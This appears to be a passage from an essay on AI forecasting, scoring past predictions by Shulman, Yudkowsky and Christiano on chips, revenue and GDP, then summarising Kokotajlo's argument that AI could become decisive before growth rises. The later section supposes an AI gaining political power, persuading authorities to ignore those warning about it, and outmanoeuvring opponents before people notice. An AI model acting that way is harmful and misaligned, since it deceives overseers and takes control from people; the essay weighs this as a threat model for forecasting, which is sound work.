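| AI chips and investment | Shulman predicted enormous growth; Yudkowsky found it plausible | US computing capacity for AI grew almost tenfold from 2023 to 2025 | Both, with Shulman firmer |
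| Coding tools | Yudkowsky and Shulman both thought regulation would not stop them | A large and fast-growing business | Both |
| Revenue | Christiano and Shulman expected a great deal before AGI; Yudkowsky expected it mainly on the economy's fringes | $100 billion a year at two companies | Christiano and Shulman |
| GDP | Christiano and Shulman expected a boom before AGI; Yudkowsky expected normal growth until very late | Close to its trend | Yudkowsky, so far |

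Shulman also predicted that chips would be worth more to their buyers than they cost. It isn't yet clear whether this is right. AI companies seem to make a modest profit on running their models, but Slok's finding suggests that most of their customers have gained little from using them so far.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky accepted that chip sales might soar but doubted that the wider economy would gain much. He imagined a world that "stays economically sad while engaging in massive AI chip usage". "Economically sad" is too gloomy for an economy growing at 2 percent, but he was right that heavy chip use could coincide with modest growth. His example of a profitable use was virtual girlfriends, which Shulman called silly. Business software has become a major source of revenue, which is closer to Shulman's list of industries.

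Shulman and Yudkowsky also discussed machine translation. Shulman thought excellent translation would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, for instance by making it easier to hire people abroad. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be shocked if the technology arrived and people used it widely, but would be much more impressed if it added to world GDP. The technology has since arrived, and any effect on growth is too small to see in total GDP figures.

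Shulman said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery caused a huge, sudden jump in AI's progress on programming or competition mathematics. Something partly like this happened when OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 24 percent. But other companies soon had similar models, and progress became predictable again. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent.

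The GDP row could still change, because a boom before AGI could come after 2026. Normal growth today counts against Christiano and Shulman's view only to the extent that AGI is close. If AGI arrived in 2028, there would be almost no time left for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI itself and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

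All of this is consistent with normal GDP growth. Revenue at the two companies is now about the size of the sector in the earlier doubling example, and that sector added little to growth in its first two years. Some sceptics were badly wrong about revenue but right about GDP.

### Could AI become decisive before GDP moves?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo warns that GDP could react to AI too late, a problem that measuring GDP better would not fix. For Kokotajlo, the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

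Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, each after some delay. But they might result from different abilities, and the delays might also differ. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together therefore has to explain why.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI could become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to replace a great many workers, so it would have to be cheaper than they are. One very clever AI might be enough to gain political power, and it could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. A political or military takeover can also be faster than building factories for new products; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not even need to take over if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the few people warning about it, because delay would then work in its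 favor. Rival governments could also keep their best AI secret, so it would never reach the market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World economic growth didn't pick up until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before output does, but disease killed much of the American population and made conquest far easier. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and claims only that the danger from AI could come before growth picks up.

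He also describes a case in which people relying on growth statistics would be falsely reassured. A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is too expensive to change the economy but clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents. Growth in world output later accelerates slowly enough to count as gradual by Christiano's test, but people lose control before the first doubling begins.

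In 2026, AI solved famous mathematical problems while GDP grew at its usual rate. This supports part of this argument, that great ability in one field can come well before fast growth, but it isn't evidence that AI is any good at seizing power.

A reader of the newsletter Import AI argues that GDP is valuable because it shows whether a predicted transformation is actually happening, even though it was never meant to give a warning. GDP covers everything people buy, so no company can raise it much by training a model to do well on a test. And if weak links limit output as much as Jones and Tonetti think, GDP will grow very fast only when AI can do many different kinds of work. That makes GDP a good but late check on claims about the breadth of AI's abilities.

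Kokotajlo would rather judge AI's arrival by whether small accidents come before large ones, how many different AI systems and leading projects there are, how worried people are, and how strange the world has become. These are closer than GDP to what determines the danger, but it is harder to agree on whether a year was strange than on whether world output had doubled.

Earlier economic signs could show some of what GDP misses. Soto and colleagues suggest tracking data-centre spending, chip prices, firms' use of AI and the productivity of the most exposed industries. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish separate accounts for AI, partly because governments that rely on taxing wages need to know early if AI is about to replace many workers. They want work to start soon because the last comparable change, counting research as investment, took decades to put into practice.
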